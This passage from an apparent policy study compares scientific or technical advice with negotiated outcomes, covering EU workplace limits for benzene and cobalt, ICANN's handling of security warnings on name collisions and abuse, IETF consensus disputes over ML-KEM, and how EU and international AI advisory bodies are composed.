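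The unions also disputed the industry's claim that monitoring equipment was not sensitive enough to check reliably whether a plant met 0.05 ppm. They cited the scientists' report, according to which established methods can detect benzene well below 0.01 ppm. Detecting benzene is easier than proving compliance across a whole plant, so the industry's concern may still have been valid. But the unions could challenge it without their own laboratory because the independent experts had already covered the subject.

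The EU adopted the negotiated figure in March 2022, in Directive 2022/431. The limit fell to 0.5 ppm in April 2024 and to 0.2 ppm in April 2026. The final value is four times the scientists' figure and a little below the 0.25 ppm the industry had offered. The 0.2 ppm limit took effect about seven years after the industry's paper, at the end of the period the industry had asked for. The 0.5 ppm step came about two years later than the industry had proposed.

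### Seven substances compared

Benzene might be an unusual case, so the table compares it with six other substances for which the scientists worked out a safe level in air and the EU later set a limit. For these substances, lawmakers adopted the value the three groups had negotiated. The values for metals cover either inhalable dust, which is all the dust a worker breathes in through the nose and mouth, or respirable dust, the finest part, which reaches deep into the lungs.

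| Substance | Scientists' value | Legal limit | Legal limit ÷ scientists' value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt, inhalable dust | 1 µg/m³ | 10 µg/m³ | 10 |
| Cobalt, respirable dust | 0.5 µg/m³ | 2.5 µg/m³ | 5 |
| Lead, in air | 4 µg/m³ | 30 µg/m³ | 7.5 |
| Lead, in workers' blood | 150 µg/litre | 150 µg/litre | 1 |
| Benzene | 0.05 ppm | 0.2 ppm | 4 |
| Nickel compounds, respirable dust | 5 µg/m³ | 10 µg/m³ | 2 |
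| Nickel compounds, inhalable dust | 30 µg/m³ | 50 µg/m³ | 1.7 |
| Acrylonitrile | 0.45 ppm | 0.45 ppm | 1 |
| 1,4-dioxane | 2 ppm | 2 ppm | 1 |
| Isoprene | 3 ppm | 3 ppm | 1 |

The legal limits are those that apply after any transitional period. Three of the seven substances have the limit the scientists recommended, and the other four have air limits 1.7 to 10 times higher. None has a limit below the recommended one. This is not in itself evidence of bias, because a limit below an already safe level would add cost without protecting anyone.

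For lead, the gap between the adopted limit and the scientists' value depends on whether exposure is measured in air or blood. The air limit is 7.5 times the scientists' value, but the blood limit, which applies in full from 2029, matches theirs. Workers also swallow lead dust from their hands, which a blood test detects and an air sample does not. Meeting the blood limit may therefore require more of employers than meeting the air limit does.

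Isoprene, used to make synthetic rubber, shows how easy it is to agree on a limit that costs little. Workers' exposure was already below the scientists' value, so the Commission concluded that a limit would bring costs and no benefit, and left isoprene out of its 2025 proposal. Parliament and the Council added it. Parliament argued that a limit would guard against future risks and give companies in every EU country the same rules.

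The table leaves out substances for which the scientists could not find a safe level, such as the polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a family of chemicals in coal tar and soot. For these, the scientists estimate how the risk of cancer rises with exposure, and the negotiators have to choose how much risk to accept. The limit can't be compared with a safe value, but risk assessment and risk management are more clearly separated than they are for benzene.

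### Cobalt from 2022 to 2026

Cobalt has the largest gap in the table. Battery makers and metalworkers use it, and it can damage the lungs and probably causes cancer. The EU had no limit of its own. National limits ranged from 10 to 500 µg/m³, and Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Slovenia had none, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

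The scientists recommended 1 µg/m³ for inhalable dust in 2022. In September 2023 the three groups agreed on 10 µg/m³, with 20 µg/m³ for the first six years. The Commission proposed the same limits in July 2025. The employers' federation BusinessEurope, the European Trade Union Confederation and SMEunited, which represents small firms, all supported the groups' opinions, though SMEunited urged the Commission not to go beyond them.

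Neither Parliament nor the Council tried to restore the scientists' figure, although both could have. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows that both negotiating positions keep the cobalt limits and the six-year transition. Parliament wanted employers to provide respiratory equipment where they could not otherwise meet the limit. It also wanted the law to describe the stakeholder committee's opinions as especially important because they come from a consensus of the three groups.

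The negotiators reached a deal on 23 June 2026 that kept the proposed limits and added isoprene, according to *Sixth review of the Carcinogens, Mutagens and Reprotoxic Substances Directive (CMRD)* (2026) by EPRS, Parliament's research service. Parliament approved the text on 6 October by 499 votes to 49, with 104 abstentions (The Brussels Times, *Dangerous chemicals face stricter limits in EU workplace safety overhaul*, 2026), and the Council approved it on 19 October. The EU published the law on 30 October as Directive 2026/2450, which includes the cobalt limits of 10 and 2.5 µg/m³ (Interempresas, *Europa redefine la protección frente a agentes cancerígenos*). If the transition runs as proposed, the full limits will apply from late 2032, about ten years after the scientists' opinion.

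### Did the stakeholders dilute the science?

Critics can point to several signs that negotiation dilutes scientific advice. The benzene limit is much closer to the industry's offer than to the scientists' value. The cobalt limit is ten times what the scientists recommended, and elected lawmakers treated the stakeholders' figure as settled. SMEunited's request suggests that some employers regard the negotiated value as the strictest limit the law may set. The planned review of the benzene limit may not lead to a further cut, since the Commission has to propose one only if it considers that appropriate.

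A legal limit may also mislead the people it protects. A worker who hears that the air meets the legal limit for benzene may reasonably assume that scientists consider it safe. Parliament recognised this problem in its 2026 negotiating position and wanted employers' training to explain the remaining risks of substances with no safe level. The stakeholder committee had already agreed on a list of those risks in December 2025. Scientists have identified a safe level for benzene, but the legal limit is higher, so the same explanation would be useful for benzene too.

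Defenders of the system reply that a limit has to take account of cost and that the stakeholders did this openly. The scientists' 0.05 ppm remains on record, and the unions cited it in the document accepting 0.2 ppm. The toxicologists did not have to sign a number they did not believe, as they would have on the mixed solvent committee that settled on 20 ppm. The 2028 review will have a definite figure to work towards.

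The groups' consensus also made it easier to get a limit at all. Before 2026, five EU countries had no national limit for cobalt, and the highest limit elsewhere was 50 times the strictest. The new EU limit for inhalable dust matches the strictest national one. In the United States, the federal workplace limit for benzene has been 1 ppm since 1987. The two systems differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show that tripartite negotiation made the difference, but it does show that an old limit can remain in place when there is no compromise.

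Employers must reduce exposure as far as is technically possible even when they already meet the limit, and the unions consider that this applies regardless of cost. In practice, an inspector can easily show that the air contains more than 0.2 ppm of benzene, but would find it harder to prove that a plant at 0.15 ppm could have reached 0.1 ppm.

The table cannot settle the dispute, because the gap would be largest where compliance is expensive whether the groups were weighing costs sensibly or the employers were simply using their bargaining power. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an independent estimate of costs and benefits, and the Commission's figures for the 2026 law provide a rough one.

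### What the gap means for workers

The Commission estimates that the 2026 limits on cobalt, polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons and 1,4-dioxane will prevent 1,676 lung cancers and 18,912 other illnesses over 40 years. Most of the other illnesses are irritation of the airways and nose, male infertility and lung disease. The limits would cost businesses about €3.8 billion over the same period, or roughly €185,000 for each illness prevented. The Commission values the health benefits at up to €1.16 billion.

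On these figures, the negotiated limits that employers accepted already cost more than three times as much as the health benefits are worth. This comparison alone would have favoured looser limits, not the scientists' stricter ones. That counts against the view that the stakeholders gave up protection that was clearly worth its cost, at least for this group of substances.

The estimates have weaknesses. The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of such assessments, rejected the first version in May 2024 and approved a revised one that December, with reservations. The result also depends on the value the Commission puts on avoiding an illness, which it based on estimates of what people would pay. The total covers several substances, so it cannot show whether a stricter limit for cobalt alone would have been worth the money.

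These totals also don't measure how many people will fall ill because the limits are looser than the scientists recommended. About 113,000 workers in the EU are exposed to cobalt, and the number is likely to grow. Parliament cites a projection that the green transition will raise cobalt consumption by about 330% by 2050. A worker exposed at the legal limit for inhalable dust will breathe in ten times as much cobalt as the scientists consider safe, but many workers are exposed to much less than the limit.

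The industry estimated that the cancer risk from 40 years of exposure to benzene at 0.5 ppm is below 2 in 10,000. If risk is proportional to exposure, it would be roughly below 8 in 100,000 at 0.2 ppm and below 2 in 100,000 at 0.05 ppm. The higher limit would then lead to at most about six more cancers than the lower one among 100,000 people who spent their whole careers at the legal limit. This is a small number, but it relies on an estimate from an interested party. The industry's experts and the scientists also believe that there is a threshold, so neither group would accept the assumption of proportional risk.

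The delay in lowering the benzene limit may have mattered as much as the gap between the scientists' value and the negotiated limit. The scientists published their value in March 2018, and the legal limit stayed at 1 ppm until April 2024. For those six years, employers could legally expose workers to the level at which the scientists had concluded that chromosome damage occurs. Six years at 1 ppm instead of 0.05 ppm adds 5.7 ppm-years of exposure (concentration multiplied by years). A worker exposed to 0.2 ppm instead of 0.05 ppm would take 38 years to build up the same excess.

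This calculation applies only to workers exposed at the limit, and the industry said most refineries and petrochemical plants were already below 0.5 ppm. The three groups took only about 15 months to agree after the scientists' opinion. Most of the remaining time went on drafting the law, passing it and giving countries two years to apply it. A law that adopted the scientists' figure would also have taken some time to pass. The Commission could shorten the wait by proposing an interim limit as soon as the scientists report, at a level that most plants already meet. The industry had been willing to accept 0.5 ppm for benzene by 2022.

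## What happens to security warnings at ICANN and the IETF

The EU's scientists publish a figure before negotiations over a chemical begin, so outsiders can measure how far the final limit is from it. Internet security warnings can seldom be reduced to a single figure, but the bodies that receive them publish most of their documents, so outsiders can follow one warning for more than a decade and see which parts of it were kept.

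### Who decides which internet endings exist

The domain name system (DNS) translates the names people type into the numerical addresses computers need. To find www.example.com, a computer first queries a root server to find the servers for .com, then queries one of those to find the server for example.com, and finally gets the address from that server. The root servers hold the list of every valid ending, such as .com, and respond that any other ending doesn't exist.

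The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California, decides which domain-name endings go on the internet's central list. It accepts applications for new endings in rounds, most recently in 2012 and 2026.

Policy on these endings begins in working groups of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), whose members come from stakeholder groups. The GNSO's council votes in two houses, and a policy needs at least a majority in each. One house contains the registries, which run the endings, and the registrars, which sell names under them. The other contains business users, trademark owners, internet providers and non-commercial users.

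ICANN's board makes the final decision, but rejecting a policy with strong support in the GNSO Council takes more than two thirds of the board. In 2023 the board declined some recommendations on new domain endings, so the bylaws required the council to meet, affirm or modify them, and explain its conclusion. The GNSO Council (2024) sent back one revised recommendation with a minority statement and a plurality statement.

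Advisory committees for governments, individual users, root server operators and security specialists work alongside this process. If governments agree on their advice, the board needs a 60% vote to reject it and must first look for a solution both sides can accept. These rules don't apply to advice from the security specialists.

### The security committee

The Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC) has a few dozen members, mostly engineers and researchers. Its members take part as individuals, and the committee "has no authority to regulate, enforce, or adjudicate", according to SSAC (2024). One member attends board meetings as a non-voting liaison.

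The committee largely chooses its own members. ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2025) records that in 2024 the committee reviewed eight members whose three-year terms were ending and approved their reappointment before the matter went to the board. This protects it from dismissals like those of the EPA's air-quality advisers, but it also leaves current members to judge who has enough expertise to join.

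These independent experts often work for stakeholders. Ram Mohan, who chaired the committee in 2024, was an executive at Identity Digital, a company that runs hundreds of domain name endings. Members publish their interests and can withdraw from subjects where they have a conflict.

A paper has the committee's consensus when its authors agree and no other member has a final objection. In 2024 the standard preface allowed for dissenting opinions or alternative views at the end of a paper, but by July 2025 it mentioned only withdrawals. If that reflects a change in practice, readers can now see who stayed out of a discussion but not who took part and disagreed. Technical dissent would then be harder to see than at the FDA, where committee members vote by name.

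### A warning about names already in use

Many companies gave their internal networks names under endings that did not exist publicly, such as .corp. Inside the office, the company's own servers resolve mail.corp. When an employee takes a laptop home, it may look up the same name in the public DNS. The root servers reply that .corp does not exist, and the lookup fails harmlessly. But if ICANN adds .corp and a stranger registers mail.corp, the result is a name collision, in which the lookup leads to the stranger's server and the laptop may send it a password.

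SSAC reported in November 2010 that the root servers were receiving many queries for domain endings that did not exist. ICANN began accepting applications for new endings in January 2012, and applicants sought about 1,400 different ones. In 2013 consultants studied the traffic for those endings, and ICANN's draft plan proposed withholding .home and .corp, according to ICANN's *Consideration of .CORP, .HOME, and .MAIL and other Collision Strings*.

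A committee of ICANN's board adopted a plan on 7 October 2013, and the first new domain endings went live on 23 October. SSAC published its main advice about two weeks later, on 7 November. It asked ICANN to work out which endings to reserve for private networks, to consider trial runs for new endings, and to prepare to remove an ending quickly if it caused harm.

A related warning had led to action much faster. Issuers of web certificates signed certificates for internal names, and one SSAC member obtained one for a name under .site, which was not yet a public ending. Anyone who kept such a certificate could use it to impersonate a real website once .site went live. ICANN told the CA/Browser Forum, the body that later voted on certificate lifetimes, in January 2013, and the forum changed its rules in February. The issuers could fix this problem themselves at little cost, but acting on the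 wider warning would have delayed applicants who had each paid ICANN $185,000.

### The rules of 2014

In July 2014 a committee of ICANN's board adopted a name collision framework, recorded in ICANN's *Board Activities and Meetings* (2014). It put off .home, .corp and .mail indefinitely. Operators of other new domain endings had to answer queries for 90 days with an unusual address, 127.0.53.53, which network administrators might notice in their logs. ICANN hoped companies would then rename their systems before strangers could register the names.

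SSAC had objected in June that the proposed method would not reach computers that use only IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. It also thought ICANN should step in for dangers other than those to human life, such as a collision that threatened national security or critical infrastructure. ICANN kept the limit to human life and a method that does not work with IPv6.

The trade journalist Kevin Murphy covered the results in *A new way to game the new gTLD program* (2024) and earlier articles. By late 2015, ICANN had received fewer than 30 reports of disruptive collisions. This suggests the temporary disruption worked or most collisions did little harm, though an office worker whose software fails is unlikely to report it to ICANN.

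In 2016 Verisign, which runs .com, published a study of software that searches the network for its connection settings. An attacker who answers such a search can take over the victim's browsing. Verisign estimated that about 238,000 of these queries a day, meant for private networks, concerned the new domain endings, but it had seen no attacks. Verisign had a commercial interest because the new endings compete with .com, but it also ran two of the root servers and could measure the traffic.

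Some people in the industry had the opposite complaint, that the board had bypassed stakeholders. A CircleID article objected that the board had made its collision plan without a GNSO policy process, or even consulting the GNSO. It also described the years-long wait of applicants for the three suspended domain endings as unfair.

### Six years of study

In November 2017 ICANN's board asked SSAC to study name collisions properly. Three months later it decided not to proceed with the applications for .home, .corp and .mail, and offered refunds. ICANN had received more than 20 applications for the three endings, including some from Google and Amazon.

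The study group was open to people from across ICANN. It had 26 members and 36 observers and held 142 open teleconferences, according to Galvin's *Name Collisions*. Matthew Thomas of Verisign was one of its two chairs. The group finished in April 2024.

One of its main findings was that the number of queries is a poor guide to harm. The three suspended endings together attract more than 100 million queries a day. But most of the .corp traffic comes from the default setting of one Microsoft product, which makes the problem easier to fix than for .home, where the queries come from many sources. Six endings, including .dev and .office, had attracted more queries than .mail before they went live, and they caused few reported collisions. The ban on .mail may therefore have been unnecessary, but nobody can tell because ICANN never let .mail go live.

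The group proposed that ICANN put each new ending into the root zone temporarily, on ICANN's own servers, before granting it to anyone. A technical review team would then collect data in one or more of four ways:

- **No interruption.** The servers record each query and reply that the name does not exist, so users notice nothing.
- **Controlled interruption.** The servers return the odd address that ICANN has used since 2014.
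- **Visible interruption.** The method is similar, but it also works over IPv6 and can warn users more directly.
- **Visible interruption and notification.** ICANN's server accepts some connections and returns a message explaining the problem.

The last method reveals the most about why a collision happens, but it also exposes the most private data. ICANN's staff worried about the legal risk. SSAC replied that if ICANN did not collect the data, whoever later ran the domain ending or registered the names could receive it, with weaker duties to protect it. ICANN would lower its own risk but expose users to a larger one.

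That argument is persuasive for endings that ICANN intends to grant, but less so for one it would have refused anyway, because the test then exposes data that might otherwise have remained private. This is one reason to reject the most dangerous endings before testing them.

On 7 September 2024 the board accepted SSAC's advice and approved all but one of the study's recommendations. It kept to its 2018 decision and refused the recommendation to let .home, .corp and .mail go through the new tests. Sinha (2024), who chaired the board, gave SSAC no technical reason for the refusal. The refused recommendation would have made the rules less restrictive, the reverse of what critics of dilution usually expect.

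### The draft rules of 2025

ICANN's staff then had to turn the study into rules for applicants. SSAC (2025) complained in April that the draft was unclear about which test methods ICANN would use, appeared to leave out the method with notification, and barely mentioned the review team. The next draft named all four methods and described the team.

In July, SSAC (2025) also asked for the rules to put the review team in charge from the first assessment, let the team keep a dangerous ending out of the root zone altogether, cover names in alternative systems such as blockchains, and let the team develop new test methods.

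The final rules in ICANN's *New gTLD Program Applicant Guidebook* clearly meet the second request. Only endings that pass the initial assessment go on to a live test. Outside contractors carry out that assessment, and the review team oversees it. The guidebook lists the original four methods, so new ones can be added only through separate operating procedures. In April, SSAC also made a small request that the experts who review an applicant's plan for preventing collisions "should" advise on improvements, but the final rules still use "may".

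The blockchain question remains in dispute. Some companies already sell names in their own systems, outside the DNS. If .example later becomes a public ending in the DNS, a criminal could register mywallet.example there. A user who knows that name from a company's system might then type it into an ordinary browser and reach the criminal's site. Ethereum Name Service, which runs one of these systems, told ICANN in early 2026 that the tests were designed for older kinds of collision and could not assess this one.

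ICANN made no changes. Staff replied in ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026) that the use of blockchain names might appear in DNS traffic and that reviewers may consult any other data they find appropriate. This reply is only partly convincing, because reviewers don't have to consult other data, and people who reach blockchain names through a browser add-on may never query the public DNS. A domain ending could therefore show little traffic there until it went live.

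The study group expected the review team to make recommendations to the board, but under the final procedures, outside panels draft the reports, a review team of ICANN staff checks them, and another group of staff makes the binding determination. ICANN argues that this separates assessment, review and decision. But everyone who reviews and decides works for ICANN, which runs the application programme.

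| SSAC's advice | First given | What ICANN did |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside endings for private networks | 2013 | Reserved .internal in 2024 |
| Consider trial runs before granting endings | 2013 | Adopted them in 2024 for the next round |
| Warn systems that use only IPv6 | 2014 | Left this out in 2014; included suitable methods for 2026 |
| Act on harms other than danger to life | 2014 | Refused in 2014; now counts harm to essential services and public confidence when it classifies an ending as high-risk |
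| Finish the collision studies before adding endings | 2021 | Followed |
| Review whether to keep adding endings at all | 2021 | Went ahead with the 2026 round |
| Test .home, .corp and .mail, as the study proposed | 2024 | Refused |
| Say explicitly that reviewers may consider alternative naming systems | 2025 | Allowed other data in the procedures, without changing the guidebook |

Most of the delayed advice took about a decade. The studies caused some of that delay, but they also improved the advice, since the early emphasis on query volume was too simple. However, SSAC had told ICANN that its warning method failed on IPv6 before ICANN adopted the method, so ICANN did not need a six-year study to learn this.

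The advice to review the whole expansion went beyond engineering. SSAC (2021) argued that adding domain endings was not consistent with ICANN's commitment to keep the internet secure and stable. But how much extra risk to accept in return for more competition is a risk-management question on which engineers have no special authority. The committee also weakened its case when it missed the working group's public comment period for lack of time and wrote to the board afterwards.

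By 17 November 2026 ICANN had 1,610 applications for new top-level domains and had begun to evaluate them, according to CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation*. The applications cover at least about 1,100 different domain endings. The guidebook limits the growth of the root zone to about 5% a month, which allows roughly 75 tests a month at first, so starting all the tests could take about a year. The first results will be better evidence on the new rules than anything available so far.

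### The security review of 2021

ICANN's bylaws require regular reviews of its security. ICANN's stakeholder groups and advisory committees nominated the team for the second review, so its membership was mixed. Its chair, Russ Housley, also sits on SSAC. In January 2021 the team published 63 recommendations, several on phishing, malware and other abuse of domain names.

Two of the proposals would have put direct pressure on registries and registrars. One would have added abuse and security experts not paid by those companies to the ICANN team that negotiates their contracts. The other would have created an emergency rule requiring each company to keep the share of its domains that were abusive below a published threshold.

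In March the Contracted Party House (2021), which represents the registries and registrars, asked the board to reject many of the recommendations. It gave three reasons:

- The contracts allow only ICANN and the companies to negotiate changes. They allow emergency rules only for an immediate threat to security or stability, and ICANN's data showed that every form of abuse except spam had declined over three years.
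- An order from the board would bypass the GNSO's policy process and disrupt work on abuse that was already under way.
- The review team had ignored public comments, including the board's own warning that it could not impose new obligations unilaterally. It had also declined the board's request for fact-based problem statements and estimates of the work involved.

The first objection was strong under contract law, and the last was a fair criticism of the report, but neither addresses whether a limit on abusive domains would protect people. A month earlier, SSAC had told the board that waiting for rules that covered every domain ending equally "effectively cedes the ground to malicious actors", who could rely on the slow policy process. The two groups were also describing different things. Total abuse can decline for three years while a few registrars still have serious abuse, which a threshold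 for each company would target.

On 22 July 2021 ICANN's board approved 13 recommendations, rejected 16 and left 34 pending. ICANN adopted neither of the two disputed proposals. It later negotiated tougher contract terms directly with the registries and registrars. Since April 2024, these companies have had to act to stop or disrupt certain kinds of abuse when they have actionable evidence of it. The terms set no maximum share of abusive domains.

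The companies' existing contracts stayed in force unless they agreed to change them, so they did not need to capture the review team to get this result. A review team with more security experts would have met the same obstacle. The letter also shows that the opposition was selective, since the registries supported greater openness about the security budget and better risk management within ICANN.

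Some recommendations were addressed through other work. In December 2024, for example, staff proposed that the board treat the review's recommendation on name collisions as fully implemented because the new collision framework covered it (ICANN (2024)).

### A minority statement on registration data

SSAC has also been one of many participants in a balanced working group. ICANN used to require registrars to publish the name and contact details of anyone who registered a domain. Investigators used these records to trace phishing sites and warn the owners of hacked ones. The EU's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018, made it risky to publish these records, and ICANN let registrars hide most of the data.

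The GNSO set up a working group to write permanent rules and gave each stakeholder group a fixed number of seats. Registries, registrars, businesses, trademark owners, internet providers, non-commercial users, governments and individual users all had members, and SSAC had two. In July 2020 the working group proposed a central system through which investigators and others could request the hidden data. Of its 22 recommendations, 14 had consensus or full consensus, six met significant opposition and two produced no agreement.

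In a minority statement filed in August, SSAC argued that the system would not give security investigators reliable and timely access to data, and that the people requesting data should not have to bear the system's costs. It also complained that the group had left important questions open, such as whether to treat companies' data differently from individuals' data.

Some of this dissent was not technical. SSAC's members are experts on how quickly investigators need a phisher's details, but how much privacy to give up for a faster investigation is a value judgment. The non-commercial members had good reasons to worry about who would use the system. Registrars also faced fines if they disclosed data unlawfully, so their caution was more than a bargaining position.

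The council approved the proposals in September 2020 over the opposition of business and trademark representatives. In 2022 ICANN estimated that the system would cost $20–27 million to build and $14–107 million a year to run. The board did not go ahead with it, and ICANN started a simpler pilot service in November 2023. SSAC was right to doubt the design, but its objection centred on slow access, while the main obstacles were cost and uncertain demand.

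SSAC could at least publish its reasons in a minority statement and keep its seats, whereas the privacy groups in the NTIA talks on facial recognition had to walk out to show that they disagreed.

SSAC had more influence with a narrower objection. The registration data policy included a procedure for urgent requests, such as those involving an immediate threat to life. In December 2023 SSAC advised the board that the proposed response times were unsuitable for emergencies. Six months later the board told the council that the recommendation needed to be reconsidered. The warning was probably easier to accept because it concerned a specific defect that people could recognise whatever they thought about privacy.

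### Rough consensus at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards, including the protocol that encrypts traffic to websites. It has no stakeholder seats, formal membership or binding votes, and anyone can join a working group's mailing list. Participants speak as individuals, like SSAC's members, although many work for companies that will use the standards.

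IETF working groups decide by rough consensus. According to Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014), a chair should ask whether anyone has an objection that the group has not dealt with, rather than count supporters. Rough consensus exists when "all issues are addressed, but not necessarily accommodated", so the group may go ahead over an objection if it has understood the point and has a reason for thinking it doesn't matter enough to change the decision.

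In Resnick's view, a proposal with a hundred supporters may still lack consensus if its five opponents have found a flaw that nobody has answered. A proposal with only five supporters may have consensus if its hundred opponents turned up only to be counted. An IETF working group chair who followed Resnick would have given no weight to the 230 silent recruits who defeated plastic conduit.

Resnick also distinguishes two kinds of compromise. Engineers may accept a slower design because it is simpler, which is a judgment about the design. They may instead drop an objection in return for support on something else, which Resnick considers a failure because the flaw remains. The mixed solvent committee made the second kind of compromise when it settled on 20 ppm, a number none of its members believed.

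The chair decides whether the group has answered an objection. Participants who disagree can complain to the chair, then to the area director who supervises the group, and then to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves standards. They can appeal further to the Internet Architecture Board.

### Bernstein's appeals

Websites commonly use elliptic-curve cryptography to agree on encryption keys. A large quantum computer could break it, and an attacker can record traffic today to decrypt later. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST approved a replacement called ML-KEM. Many browsers now use a hybrid of the two, so an attacker has to break both. The disputed draft describes how to use ML-KEM alone.

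In April 2025 the chairs of the relevant working group asked whether it should adopt the draft as a group project. Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who opposed adoption, counted 22 people in favor, two of them conditionally, and seven against. The chairs declared consensus. Bernstein complained to them, then to the area director, and then appealed to the IESG. In November 2025 the draft still reached working group last call, the stage before the group sends a document on for approval. The dispute continued into 2026.

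Bernstein argues that ML-KEM is young and could have an undiscovered weakness. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, another candidate in NIST's competition, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real traffic in 2019, but in a hybrid with elliptic-curve cryptography, which still protected the data. Keeping the elliptic-curve part adds 32 bytes in each direction, compared with more than 1,000 for ML-KEM. Bernstein also suspects that the US National Security Agency is using its purchasing power to promote a weaker option. He argues that seven opponents out of 29 participants are too many to claim general agreement.

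Supporters reply that the draft would not require anyone to drop the hybrid and does not recommend ML-KEM alone for general use. Some customers, including US agencies with national security systems, have requirements that favour ML-KEM alone. Supporters argue that products will support it anyway, so a careful public specification is better than several private ones. They add that a single method needs less code, so there are fewer places for mistakes. The chairs and the area director judged that the group had discussed the objections and that adoption is only the start of work on a document.

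Under RFC 7282, rough consensus depends on whether the group has answered the objections, so the count of 22 supporters to seven opponents does not settle the matter. In reply to the argument about a hidden weakness, the supporters mostly did not claim that ML-KEM alone is as safe as the hybrid. Instead of disputing the size of the risk, they argued that the IETF should document an option that some users want, even if it leaves less margin for error.

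A chair could reasonably accept that reply, because Resnick's rule allows a group to accept a risk it understands. But the chair should then say that the group accepted the risk and explain why. Bernstein's strongest procedural complaint is that the announcement of consensus did not explain how the group had resolved the objections. A short written answer to each objection would have made the appeals easier to judge, whichever side was right.

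Bernstein has both expertise and a stake in the subject. He designed the elliptic-curve method used in the most common hybrid and helped design rivals to ML-KEM. Some supporters work for companies that sell to governments. The IETF does not sort participants by interest or have a limit like ANSI's one-third rule, so it is hard to show whether one side had too large a share of the discussion. Such a limit could address the complaint about influence, but the group would still have to judge how likely ML-KEM is to fail.

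Interests still conflict at the IETF, even though it has no stakeholder seats. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe found that the IETF took longer to agree on standards as commercial participation grew during the 1990s. He compared standards with the IETF's other documents, which have lower commercial stakes, so general growth in the workload is unlikely to explain the whole slowdown. The study measured time, not security, so it cannot show whether the slower standards were more secure.

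### Influence and legitimacy at ICANN

The best survey evidence on ICANN comes from the political scientists Hortense Jongen and Jan Aart Scholte, who interviewed 467 people from its board, staff and wider community. In *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (2021), they reported fairly high average confidence in the organisation. In a later article, they found that many participants perceived large inequalities of influence, for example between regions or between fluent and less fluent English speakers, and considered them a problem. These perceptions were only weakly related to whether people thought ICANN was legitimate.

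So participants can approve of a balanced institution without believing its members have equal influence. The interviews covered people already involved, and those who had given up or never heard of ICANN might be less content. The interviews also did not test whether ICANN's decisions made the DNS safer.

Money can give some participants more influence than their share of seats suggests. Registries and registrars provide most of ICANN's income through their contract fees, and many employ people whose job includes following its policy work. Volunteers representing non-commercial users usually have to fit this work around another job. These facts show an opportunity for influence, but to establish its effect, researchers would need to compare what each group asked for with what ICANN adopted across many decisions.

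ICANN's *Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC) Advice*, a public register, shows when the board received each paper and when ICANN closed it, but closing a paper does not mean following its advice. ICANN closed the 2013 collision advice in May 2021, more than three years before it adopted trial runs. In December 2024 it closed five papers on one day, including a December 2010 report on the growth of the root zone. It closed SSAC's July 2025 comments on the collision rules one day after the committee issued them, while ICANN was still finishing the guidebook.

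## How advisory bodies on AI are composed

ICANN's published files go back more than a decade, so readers can trace a warning from when it was given to what happened afterward. The bodies that advise governments on AI are much younger, and nobody can yet check most of their judgments against later events. But their membership rules are public and some publish drafts, so outsiders can see who controls the advice and sometimes how the text changed.

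| Body | Who takes part | Who decides | What happens to dissent | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2018–2019 | 52 members from companies, universities and civil society | The whole group, by consensus | The draft admitted a disagreement; one member criticised the final text in the press | Voluntary ethics guidelines |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2024–2025 | Nearly 1,000 participants and 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs | The chairs and vice-chairs | Participants comment on each draft | A code that many large developers signed |
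| EU Advisory Forum, 2026 | 174 stakeholders, balanced by interest | The members, under their own rules | Commercial and non-commercial members each have a co-chair | Discussing what to work on |
| EU Scientific Panel, 2026 | 60 independent experts, spread by nationality | A majority for alerts, a third for information requests | The founding regulation does not mention minority opinions | Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic |
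| European AI standards committee, since 2021 | Specialists sent by national standards bodies | Consensus, then a weighted vote by country | Written comments; countries can vote no | Standards are behind schedule |
| UN scientific panel on AI, 2026 | 40 independent experts, spread by region | The panel | The first brief keeps findings apart from future scenarios | A brief on loss of control |
| International AI Safety Report, since 2024 | Independent writers, with advisers nominated by governments | The chair and the writers | The text describes where experts disagree | Two full reports |

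These bodies differ most in who controls the wording. In the 2018 group and the standards committee, the people with a stake in the result have to agree on the text. For the code and the International AI Safety Report, a few independent experts write the text and everyone else comments on it.

### The red lines of 2019

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines. Its largest group of members came from companies and trade associations. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former president of Nokia.

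Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, counted only four ethicists among the 52 members. The group asked him and a machine-learning specialist from the retailer Zalando to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and AI systems that people can no longer understand or control.

Metzinger described what happened next in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, as the Commission published the guidelines. The chair asked whether the group could drop the word "non-negotiable". Many industry members, and others who wanted a positive vision, then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The final text used "critical concerns" instead, and Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague".

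This account comes from one disappointed member, but the public record supports part of it. The December 2018 draft already used the heading "critical concerns" and stated that members had not agreed on how serious those concerns were. The final guidelines moved the subject to a list of examples near the end.

There are good replies to Metzinger's criticism. He conceded that the guidelines were the best available anywhere. They were also voluntary, so a ban in them would have bound nobody. Two months later the same group recommended banning the mass scoring of individuals. The weaker wording in the guidelines did not stop lawmakers from prohibiting social scoring in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, although the Act does not cover military systems.

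Whether to ban a use of AI is also a question of risk management, on which ethicists have no special authority. The objection is stronger for the last item on Metzinger's list, because whether people can control a system is partly a question of fact. The phrase "red lines" returned in September 2025, when more than 200 scientists and AI experts called for international red lines, according to eco's *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week*.

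### The Advisory Forum

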